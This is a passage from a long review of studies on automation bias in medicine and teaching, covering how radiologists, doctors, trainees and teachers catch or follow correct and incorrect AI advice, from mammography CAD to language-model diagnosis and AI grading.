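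The gain shrinks too, though by much less. The software had found the aneurysms in the study, but at the typical sensitivity the paper cites, 91.2%, it would flag about 18 of the 20 patients. The inexperienced readers would then find four to six extra patients, depending on how many of the unflagged aneurysms they noticed themselves. There would be about four to six false alarms for each extra patient found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what follows a false alarm. Another MRI scan mainly brings expense and worry, but some patients go on to have an angiogram, in which doctors thread a tube through an artery, and that has its own risks.

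Other studies also suggest that less specialized readers have more to gain from AI. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, mentions a 2026 study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, cite chest X-ray studies in which AI helped junior readers most. In their own experiment, 231 emergency doctors looked for collapsed lungs on X-rays, with software that was always right. When doctors had missed a subtle case and then saw the software's mark, they ordered a more detailed scan 62% of the time. Doctors who never changed their minds would have missed all of those patients, even though they would also be safe from false flags.

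### Cancers that the software misses

So far the specialists have caught the software's errors fairly well, but most of those errors were false alarms. Many of the Munich readers assumed that the makers had tuned the software to miss as little as possible, and they worried little about aneurysms it might overlook. Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the software misses one.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI product. Cameras tracked their eyes both times. The set included 40 cancers, 14 of which the software had missed.

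On those 14 cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers found to five or six. With AI, readers missed cancers that they had been able to see without it six weeks earlier.

On the 14 normal mammograms that the software wrongly flagged, readers correctly cleared a median of 39% with the software, up from 21% without it. They may have been sceptical of the flags, or the low scores on some flags may have reassured them. The software marked any area that it scored at 10 or more out of 100, so some flags indicated little suspicion. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a normal mammogram with three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers judged something on it suspicious without AI, but only two did when shown the marks. If the 35% scores reassured them,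 they were following the software rather than overruling it.

The eye-tracking suggests that readers searched a little less when the software marked nothing. On the cancers it missed, their eyes came to rest 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. Taib's team attributes the readers' misses to this reduced effort (Hall 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). But a 6% drop seems too small to explain why readers found almost half as many cancers. Some of them may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

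The same shift of attention can be useful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), another eye-tracking study of mammography, radiologists using AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. Looking less at the rest of the breast saves effort when the software has marked the right place, but it can lead radiologists to miss a cancer the software didn't mark.

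In Taib and colleagues' experiment, every reader used the AI in the second round, a weakness that Kim and colleagues avoided. The readers may have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms simply because they had become less inclined to call anything suspicious. But their eye movements changed only on the mammograms that the software got wrong, which suggests that the software was the cause.

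Nearly all of the readers were experienced at reading scans, so the experiment doesn't show whether trainees would have missed even more. Hall notes that these readers had little practice with AI.

Software in use misses a much smaller share of cancers than the 14 in 40 missed in this test, and its overall effect on screening appears to be good. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial, MASAI, that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or to screening with AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Cancers that caused symptoms before the next screening were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000) than without it (1.76), which suggests that radiologists using AI were not overlooking many cancers they would otherwise have caught.

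Taib's team advises manufacturers to focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false flags. That advice is reasonable for software that only specialists will use, but the residents in Munich were much worse than the specialists at dismissing false flags. Reducing misses usually means flagging more places, so a setting that protects experienced readers from omission errors could lead trainees into more commission errors.

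## Radiology studies where experience did not protect

In the early 2000s, experienced readers missed cancers that computer-aided detection (CAD) had left unmarked, as the British screeners later did with AI software. CAD is an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram but offers no diagnosis. In one analysis, the best readers' performance fell the most when they used CAD. Larger studies of modern AI have since found that years of experience do little to predict who benefits from it.

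### Cancers without a mark

A British trial asked 50 professional readers to judge 180 mammograms with and without ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection (CAD) product, and found no significant effect on their accuracy. But ImageChecker missed too few cancers in that trial to show how readers respond when it fails. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore put together 60 new cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Thirty had cancer, and ImageChecker had missed 20 of those, marking only the wrong places or nothing at all. Twenty readers judged the cases with the CAD marks, and 19 others judged them without.

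| Share of cancers that readers recalled for more tests | Without CAD | With CAD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD marked the cancer (10 cases) | 90% | 81% | −9 points |
| CAD marked only other places (11 cases) | 66% | 53% | −13 points |
| CAD marked nothing (9 cases) | 46% | 21% | −25 points |

The drop on correctly marked cancers could be due to chance, or the readers with CAD may have been more reluctant to call anything suspicious. They also cleared slightly more of the normal cases. Alberdi and colleagues recruited the second group only after seeing the first group's surprisingly poor results, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. If a difference between the groups explains nine points of each drop, the missing marks explain about 16 points of the 25-point drop.

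Six senior readers learned where each cancer was and then rated how hard it was to find. The researchers concluded that six of the 30 cancers were probably undetectable on a mammogram. Even with those six excluded, readers recalled 54% of the unmarked cancers without CAD and 33% with it.

All of the readers worked in breast screening, and everyone in the CAD group had used ImageChecker in an earlier trial, so neither inexperience nor unfamiliarity with the tool explains the result. ImageChecker missed about a third of the cancers in that trial, compared with two-thirds in this study, so their experience had taught them to expect better performance than they got. It also tended to mark many harmless places, about two per case in an earlier evaluation, so a mammogram without any marks looked reassuring. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards, and four of those ten thought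 that ImageChecker had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial.

### Help for weaker readers, harm for the best

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the original trial to see whether CAD had opposite effects that were hidden in the average. Each of the 50 readers had judged every case both with and without CAD, in random order. The researchers measured each reader's skill without CAD as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so guessing scores 0 and perfect reading scores 1. The readers scored from 0.37 to 0.76. The researchers also rated the difficulty of each of the 60 cancers by the share of readers who missed it without CAD.

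With CAD, the 44 readers who scored below 0.65 found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, or less than one extra cancer each. The six best readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 hardest cancers with CAD, or about two fewer each. Without CAD, the best readers had found 40% of the hardest cancers and the others 29%. A fall of 14.5 points would bring the best readers down to about 26%, so CAD seems to have erased their advantage on these cancers.

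ImageChecker had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 hardest. It therefore helped least on the cases where readers needed it most. The best readers got more of those cases right unaided, so the tool's failures could turn more of their correct answers into wrong ones.

The finding about the best readers is uncertain. It rests on six people, and the plausible range for their loss runs from 3 to 26 points. The researchers also chose the dividing lines after seeing where CAD appeared to help and harm. Luck could explain part of the loss too, since some of the six may have ranked at the top because they were lucky in the round without CAD, and would then probably have done worse in the other round anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that luck mattered much, because readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with how many cancers they found without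 CAD, but the correlation narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08).

### The same advice from a computer or a colleague

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant judged eight X-rays that came with suggested diagnoses. Six of the suggestions were accurate and two were wrong. Human experts wrote all of them, but half of the participants believed the advice came from an AI system called CHEST-AI, and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist named Dr. S. Johnson.

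| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted both wrong suggestions | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Rejected both wrong suggestions | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice | 40 points | 38 points |

The first two rows imply that radiologists rejected about 50% of the wrong suggestions and the other physicians about 38%. Radiologists also did better by a similar margin when the advice was right, at roughly 90% against 75%. They were better at reading chest X-rays in general, but the quality of the advice affected their accuracy just as much as it affected the other physicians'. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, by contrast, the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice was 60 points for novices and 37 for specialists.

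This experiment, like that one, was weaker because nobody read the images without advice. Its scoring was also generous, since a doctor who rejected a wrong diagnosis counted as correct even if she replaced it with another wrong one.

Radiologists rated the quality of advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as coming from an AI, while the other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. The label did not significantly affect accuracy in either group. Radiologists who express scepticism about an AI tool in a hospital survey could therefore still follow its errors as readily as they would follow a colleague's.

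Gaube and colleagues also found that none of the traits they examined, including years of practice and knowledge of AI, identified the doctors who accepted both wrong suggestions. But each doctor saw only two wrong suggestions. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of rejecting a wrong suggestion, a quarter would accept both by luck and another quarter would reject both. The actual figures were 27.5% and 28.3%. Most of the apparent difference between gullible and critical radiologists could therefore be chance, which would help explain why no trait predicted it.

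### Who gains from assistance

In a longer experiment, 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI model called CheXpert. The errors in these predictions were real model errors, whereas most studies in this area plant errors deliberately. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analyzed the results of 140 of these radiologists to find out which ones benefited from the AI.

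The radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 findings, and Yu and colleagues measured how far these estimates were from the average opinion of five chest specialists, on a scale from 0 to 100. With the AI, the half of the radiologists who responded best improved by an average of 0.47 points, and the other half got worse by 0.36.

Years of experience, specializing in chest radiology, and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict which radiologists would gain more from AI. When the researchers combined all three in one model, the radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points and the rest by 0.09. However, radiologists who were more accurate without AI tended to remain more accurate with it. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a review that pools many studies, similarly found that junior doctors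 using AI were less accurate than senior ones after adjusting for the type of scan. So experience can still matter for final accuracy even if it does not predict how much a doctor gains from AI.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether radiologists' skill predicts how much they gain from AI, and showed how easily luck can produce a false answer. Suppose two radiologists each get 16 out of 20 cases right on average. In the round without AI, one is lucky and gets 18, while the other gets 14. If the AI has no effect, both will probably score about 16 when they use it. The AI will then appear to have helped the radiologist who scored 14 and harmed the one who scored 18.

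Measuring skill on one set of cases and the gain from AI on another keeps the same luck from affecting both numbers. Yu and colleagues found that less accurate radiologists seemed to gain significantly more from AI when both were measured on the same cases, but the pattern was no longer significant when they used separate cases.

Luck can also hide a real pattern, because a score based on a few dozen cases puts some good readers in the weak group and some weak readers in the good group, making the groups look more alike than they are. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, did find a pattern after including all 227 radiologists and accounting for their calibration, meaning how closely a person's confidence matches their accuracy. Radiologists gained more from AI if they were less accurate than others with equal calibration, or better calibrated than others with equal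 accuracy. Because accurate radiologists also tended to be well calibrated, the two effects partly cancel out in an analysis of accuracy alone.

These effects are modest. A radiologist who was one standard deviation more accurate than average gained about 0.7 percentage points less from AI, in an experiment where the average gain was 0.5 percentage points. Neither effect was significant when Martin analysed only 140 radiologists, so Yu and colleagues may have had too few radiologists to detect them.

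Both analyses measure who gains from AI overall, not who catches its errors. When the AI's estimate was off by more than 80 points, radiologists' estimates got worse by an average of 17 points. But Yu and colleagues had only 371 such readings, compared with more than 176,000 in which the AI was off by less than 20. If these large errors worsened experienced radiologists' estimates by only half as much, their average result would improve by less than 0.02 points, which no study of this size could detect. Experience might therefore protect radiologists from the AI's worst mistakes without the effect showing up in these results.

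### Counting the same evidence twice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why the AI helped so little in their experiment. They focused on two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest, on which the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve. Their accuracy rose when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, and fell when its prediction was uncertain.

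Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. One is that radiologists, on average, gave the AI too little weight. In the best-fitting model, they gave their own judgment a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence 0.26, where 1 is full weight.

The other mistake is treating the AI's prediction as independent of what the radiologist has already seen. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia, then sees a shadow that is four times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. That raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI analyses the same X-ray and also gives 80%. If its answer rests entirely on the same shadow, it adds no new evidence, and she should stay at 80%. If she treats it as separate evidence, she counts the shadow twice, multiplying the odds by four again to get 16 to 1, or 94%.

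Double-counting can even move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain condition, and she puts this patient's chance at 60%, while the AI's estimate is 30%. Because 30% is well above the usual 10%, she treats it as additional evidence of disease. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would raise her estimate to about 67%. But the AI used the same image and still gave a much lower figure, which is probably a reason to lower her estimate. If she made the same mistake but gave both sources full weight, her estimate would be 85%. Underweighting the AI therefore limits the damage from double-counting, though it also wastes some of the AI's good advice.

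This explains how radiologists can rely on AI too little on average and still do worse with it than without it. Encouraging them to trust the AI more would address their under-reliance but worsen the harm from using it.

### Assigning cases instead of assisting

Radiologists sometimes did worse when they saw the AI's prediction, although a perfectly rational radiologist never would, since she could ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore calculated what would happen if a hospital used the prediction to decide whether to assign each case to the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist with the AI.

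When the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, radiologists did better with its help than without, but the AI alone did better still. When its prediction was uncertain, radiologists did best without seeing it. They also took about 4% longer with AI assistance. A radiologist with AI was therefore the best choice in few cases.

The number of cases that should go to radiologists depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI would decide almost every case if a miss cost less than $100. If a miss were very costly, radiologists would take part in about half of the cases, mostly without the AI. Compared with having radiologists read every case, the most accurate division of cases would save about $4.90 of the $10 cost of each reading and lead to fewer costly errors.

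The calculation treats one finding at a time, whereas a real X-ray may show several. It also assumes that radiologists would behave as they did in the experiment, but they might become more suspicious of every image if they knew they were getting only the cases that the AI found difficult. Finally, it assumes that they would keep making the same mistakes. If training could teach radiologists to combine the AI's evidence with their own correctly, it would make sense to give them the AI's help far more often.

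### Why the studies disagree

The studies that found a clear advantage for specialists mostly tested errors that a specialist could see. Readers in the Munich aneurysm experiment could check the false flags, but when CAD left a cancer unmarked, readers had no flag to check. Gaube and colleagues found large gaps in results between right and wrong advice on two X-rays with abnormalities in places doctors often overlook, behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs. Expertise may help more with judging a finding than with searching for one that the software has missed.

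The difference between seeded and natural errors does not by itself explain why experience protected readers in some studies and not in others. Natural errors could be harder to catch, because software tends to fail on the same cases as people, as ImageChecker did. But specialists resisted the aneurysm software's natural errors well, while Gaube and colleagues seeded their errors and found that wrong advice affected both groups about equally.

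Evidence from ordinary hospital work, where all errors occur naturally, is hard to interpret. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs on more than 117,000 scans. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. Experience had no clear relationship with how often a radiologist agreed with the AI. Rejections may have fallen because radiologists learned that the AI was usually right, or because they stopped checking it. The data cannot show which explanation is right, because the study measured agreement and had no independent record of which scans showed a clot.

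The largest differences on both sides come from small samples, which is a reason to doubt them. Dratsch and colleagues and the Munich team each tested only a handful of specialists, and Povyakalo and colleagues' finding that the best readers lost the most depends on six people.

The definition of "experienced" also differs between the studies. Yu and colleagues split their radiologists at six years of experience, so the less experienced group included people who had practised for several years. The inexperienced readers in Munich and in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues were still new to the kind of scan they were reading. If most of the protection comes in the first year or two of reading one kind of scan, both sets of results could be right.

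Beyond that stage, years of practice may be a poor guide to skill. All 227 radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment were professionals, yet their accuracy varied widely. A hospital would learn more about which radiologists an AI tool will mislead by testing them on cases the tool gets wrong than by looking at their years of service. It would need far more than two such cases per person.

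## Doctors given wrong diagnoses by AI

A radiologist can often check a false mark on a scan in seconds because she knows exactly where to look, but a chatbot's diagnosis is harder to check. Sánchez suggests that judging a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. If so, the doctors who most need the advice are the least able to check it. In experiments on ear infections, autism and skin disease, less experienced doctors and students usually followed wrong advice more often. But experienced doctors also abandoned many correct answers, and doctors at every level rejected a good deal of correct advice.

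### Doctors trained to question AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The course covered what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual references and choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions.

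Half of the doctors received ChatGPT's six suggestions unaltered, while the other half received them with errors the researchers had planted in three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes these errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

Doctors earned points for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, giving evidence for and against each, choosing a leading diagnosis and proposing next steps, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025). Doctors given error-free suggestions averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed suggestions averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range from 8 to 20. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

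These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, doctors who had flawed advice chose the right leading diagnosis in about 62% of the altered cases, compared with about 90% for the other group. Doctors with flawed advice still got most of the altered cases right, perhaps partly because some never opened the suggestions.

The trial had no group without access to ChatGPT's suggestions, so the gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. If the doctors would have been right 75% of the time alone, for example, about half of the 29-point gap would be the benefit of good advice that the second group missed. The trial also can't show whether the course helped. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it, and untrained doctors might have done worse. With only 22 doctors in each group, the trial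 was too small to show much about whether senior doctors resist errors better than junior ones.

### Wrong advice about eardrums

A Swedish experiment, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), was large enough to compare levels of experience. Its 259 participants were general practitioners, doctors training to become general practitioners, and medical students. They saw 21 photographs of eardrums and had 30 seconds for each to choose between a normal eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum and an acute infection. The distinction affects treatment because doctors often prescribe antibiotics for acute infections.

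The participants then saw the same photographs in a different order, this time with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI. The probabilities, which one of the researchers had made up, favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

Hedman and colleagues report an "automation bias" ratio for each group. For cases in which a participant was right at first and the AI was wrong, it divides the number of right answers participants gave up by the number they kept. Across all groups, participants gave up 174 right answers and kept 148, a ratio of about 1.2. A second ratio covers cases in which the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right. It divides the number of mistakes participants kept by the number they corrected. The table converts both ratios into percentages.

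| Clinical experience | Automation-bias ratio | Right answers given up when the AI was wrong | Mistakes kept when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 1.4 | 58% | 52% |
| Up to 5 years | 1.2 | 55% | 50% |
| 6 to 10 years | 1.1 | 52% | 43% |
| 11 years or more | 0.9 | 47% | 40% |

The students gave up more of their right answers than the most experienced doctors did, and they also kept more of their wrong ones. They seem to have been worse at telling which advice to take. Gullibility alone would not explain this, because gullible students would have accepted the good advice as readily as the bad. Urging the students to be more sceptical might save some of their right answers, but they would probably correct even fewer of their mistakes.

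Hedman and colleagues treat a ratio above 1, which means that people gave up more than half of their right answers, as a sign that the AI misled them. They therefore conclude that the most experienced doctors were not misled, even though these doctors, with a ratio of 0.9, gave up 47% of their right answers. On the three photographs with wrong advice, the most experienced doctors' accuracy fell 20 points, from 56% to 36%, while the students' fell 18 points, from 35% to 17%. As in the invented example of novices and experts, the experienced doctors lost a smaller share of their right answers but started with more of them.

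The gains when the AI was right were also similar, at 14 points for the students and 16 for the most experienced doctors. Both groups would therefore break even with an AI that was right about 56% of the time. The invented AI was right 86% of the time, so both did better with it overall.

Some of the switching had nothing to do with the AI. Participants changed a right answer to a wrong one 9% of the time even when the AI agreed with the right answer, presumably because many of their first answers were guesses. The three photographs with wrong advice were also harder. Without the AI, participants got 41% of them right, compared with 67% of the others, so more of their right answers on those three were probably lucky. The difference between students and experienced doctors could reflect how sure each group was of its answers on those three photographs, and three photographs are too few to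 show how either group would respond to wrong advice in general.

### Ten decisions about autism

The gap between trainees and qualified clinicians looks much wider in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had built software that reads a child's medical notes and suggests a diagnosis by counting how many of the official criteria for autism the notes meet. It also underlines sentences describing relevant behaviour, so clinicians can see what the suggestion is based on. Eleven clinicians who had completed their medical training and ten who had not each judged four real cases, two with the software and two without.

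Participants using the software made the right decision 62.5% of the time when its suggestion was correct and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong. Trainees were right 69% of the time when the suggestion was correct and never when it was wrong. Qualified clinicians did slightly better with wrong suggestions (67%) than with correct ones (56%).

These percentages are based on very few decisions. The software was wrong in only ten, four made by trainees and six by qualified clinicians. The trainees' 0% therefore means none out of four. Leroy and colleagues suggest that the qualified clinicians may have been too sceptical of correct suggestions, but they were right in 9 of 16 such decisions and the trainees in 11 of 16, a difference of two. The interaction between training and the software's correctness was statistically significant, but the test treated decisions by the same person as independent,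 which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

In one case, the researchers accidentally left in a sentence saying that the child had autism, while the software suggested that he did not. Four of the six participants who saw this suggestion still got the case wrong, as did three of the six who judged it without the software. Qualified clinicians were right in two of four decisions with the wrong suggestion and in neither of two without it. Wrong advice is unlikely to have helped them, so the difference is probably due to chance, which can have a large effect on results from so few decisions.

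Participants were no less confident when the software was wrong. On a scale from 0 to 2, their average confidence was 1.40 with wrong suggestions and 1.31 with correct ones. A supervisor who reviews only cases a trainee feels unsure about would therefore miss many of the errors.

### Specialists change their answers less

Studies with real chatbot output also suggest that doctors are more open to advice outside their specialty. In *ChatGPT in the diagnosis and management of complex polyneuropathies*, neurologists judged cases of widespread nerve damage before and after seeing ChatGPT-4o's answers. Non-specialists changed 21.8% of their responses, while specialists in such disorders changed 9.1%. The non-specialists' accuracy on the leading diagnosis rose only from 63% to 65.4%, so most of their changes either cancelled out or did not affect whether that diagnosis was right.

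Advice can also narrow the gap between junior and senior doctors. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested 28 physicians at four levels of experience on five cases of rare blood disease. Doctors who had just finished their residency scored significantly lower than blood specialists before seeing a language model's candidate diagnoses, but no significant differences remained afterward. With seven doctors at each level, the study could have missed a fairly large difference. If junior doctors catch up by adopting the model's answers, they would presumably fall behind again when those answers are wrong.

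### Whether explanations make errors more convincing

Many researchers worry that a language model's errors are harder to resist than an incorrect mark on a scan, because the model gives fluent, confident reasons for them. Sánchez, writing in October 2026, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. To test it, researchers would need to give doctors the same wrong diagnosis either alone or with an explanation.

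In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone. The other three received GPT-4's advice as either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each. The researchers kept whatever errors GPT-4 made.

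| Format of the advice | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |
| List of five (first item) | 65% | 63–80% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was correct. Step-by-step reasoning was about three times as long as the single-diagnosis format, but radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with either. Their overall accuracy with step-by-step reasoning was 12 points higher than when they worked alone and 7 points higher than with the single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues think radiologists could check the reasoning and see where it went wrong. The pattern was broadly similar for radiologists with more than 12 years in the specialty and those with less.

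The list misled people far more often. A list of five may look complete and discourage a doctor from thinking of a sixth possibility. But GPT-4 also got more cases wrong with the list (seven) than with step-by-step reasoning (four), and radiologists might have got some of the extra three wrong on their own. The experiment counted any matching answer as following the advice, so it can't separate those cases from over-reliance. The "single diagnosis" was also not quite a bare label, since it averaged 63 words and sometimes repeated details of the case.

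Citations may be more persuasive than reasoning. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that looks up passages in medical guidelines and a textbook, then answers a question and cites them. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw CORA's choice and its sources, rated whether each source supported that choice, and could change their own answer.

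The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, a physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians who thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 of these decisions (92%). Those who thought at least one source did kept theirs in only 8 of 23 (35%). Of the 46 participants, 33 had practised for at least four years after residency.

Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random, so the sources may not have caused the switches. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already doubted their own answers may have found the sources more convincing. The questions with apparently supportive sources may also have been the hardest. Still, none of the sources could have proved a wrong answer. A passage can discuss the right disease or drug without answering the question, and a physician who reads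 it quickly may mistake it for proof.

The concern that fluent explanations increase over-reliance is therefore still mostly an assumption. In the study that came closest to testing it, wrong diagnoses were not noticeably more persuasive with step-by-step reasoning than with a short answer. Lists and citations seem riskier, but neither study isolates their effect.

These experiments also used models that newer ones now outperform. Chanda and colleagues ran CORA on Llama-4 Scout for the physicians because hospitals can run that model on their own computers. On a larger set of questions, CORA running on GPT-5 was right 93% of the time. Physicians using that version would see fewer errors, but nobody in the study used it, so we don't know whether they would catch a larger or smaller share of those errors.

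### Right advice that doctors reject

Doctors who can resist an AI's errors may also resist its good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases using either GPT-4 and their usual references or the references alone. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or written poor prompts.

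In both of the larger experiments that recorded answers before and after the advice, doctors ended up with more wrong answers by rejecting correct advice than by accepting incorrect advice. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment started out wrong in 171 decisions in which CORA was right, and didn't adopt its answer in 61 of them. CORA was wrong in 48 decisions, and in 17 of those the physicians gave up a right answer for a wrong one. In the eardrum experiment, participants kept 746 wrong answers when the AI was right and gave up 174 right answers when it was wrong.

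This is mainly because both systems were right far more often than wrong, so participants had many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. Training that made doctors equally more suspicious of good and bad advice would probably lower their accuracy with tools this good. More suspicion could still be better where following a wrong diagnosis does much more damage than rejecting a right one.

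*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) tested whether doctors distrust AI even when it is exactly as accurate as a tool they already use. In the study, 372 Danish primary care physicians judged written cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after receiving a test result. The researchers varied only the result's label, randomly telling some physicians that the result came from an AI and others that it came from a dipstick, a chemical strip that doctors routinely use to test urine. Physicians who saw the AI label changed their estimates 41% less than those who saw the dipstick label.

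About a third of the physicians largely ignored the AI. Their clinics used less technology in general, but they resembled the other physicians in their clinical practice and prescribing. So their reluctance seems to have more to do with technology than with how they treat patients. In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, by contrast, labeling advice as coming from an AI rather than an unfamiliar colleague did not significantly change doctors' accuracy. Doctors may trust an unfamiliar colleague's advice less than a test they have used for years.

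The Danish physicians who did use the AI often misread its results. They treated positive and negative results as equally informative, though they were not. Suppose a test flags 90% of infected patients but also 50% of healthy ones, and half of the patients are infected. A negative result lowers the chance of infection from 50% to about 17%, while a positive result raises it only to about 64%. A physician who takes both results equally seriously will treat too many healthy people. The physicians also double-counted evidence when they saw a second result that added nothing to the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues found similar double-counting among radiologists. Huang and colleagues report that the Danish physicians' mistakes led to more antibiotic prescriptions with the AI, even though the physicians gave it less weight than a dipstick test.

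Evidence from ordinary practice is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real clinics, checked whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments of their patients. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had received the assessments from notes by doctors who hadn't, and their diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison covered consultations in general, not just those in which the chatbot was wrong, and a doctor who copied a sound assessment would often have written much the same note without it.

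## Teachers and consultants familiar with AI tools

The trial of AI-trained doctors couldn't show whether their course helped, because it had no untrained doctors for comparison. Experiments with teachers, consultants and the general public provide more evidence about whether familiarity with AI helps people catch its mistakes. They measure familiarity in different ways, from confidence with technology to a quiz about AI, and none shows that it reliably helps. Two seem to show that it makes people worse at catching mistakes, though the evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest.

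### A wrong mark beside the right answer

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek schoolteachers, with an average of about 20 years' experience, to re-mark a student's exercise in their own subject. Each exercise came with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told a random half of the teachers that the mark came from a colleague, and the other half that it came from an AI grading system.

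The suggested mark was always 5, which was always wrong, and a checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. The others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient.

The main outcome was the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

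gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 in place had a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0.

| Average gap | Mark from a colleague | Mark from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested mark too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Suggested mark too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers left more of the error uncorrected if they thought an AI had given the mark. Goulas and colleagues report a 22% increase, but the raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%. The larger figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties, and estimates the difference at 0.30 points (plausible range 0.10 to 0.50). Random assignment should already have made the two groups similar, so an adjustment that raises the estimate by half is a reason to treat the exact figure with caution.

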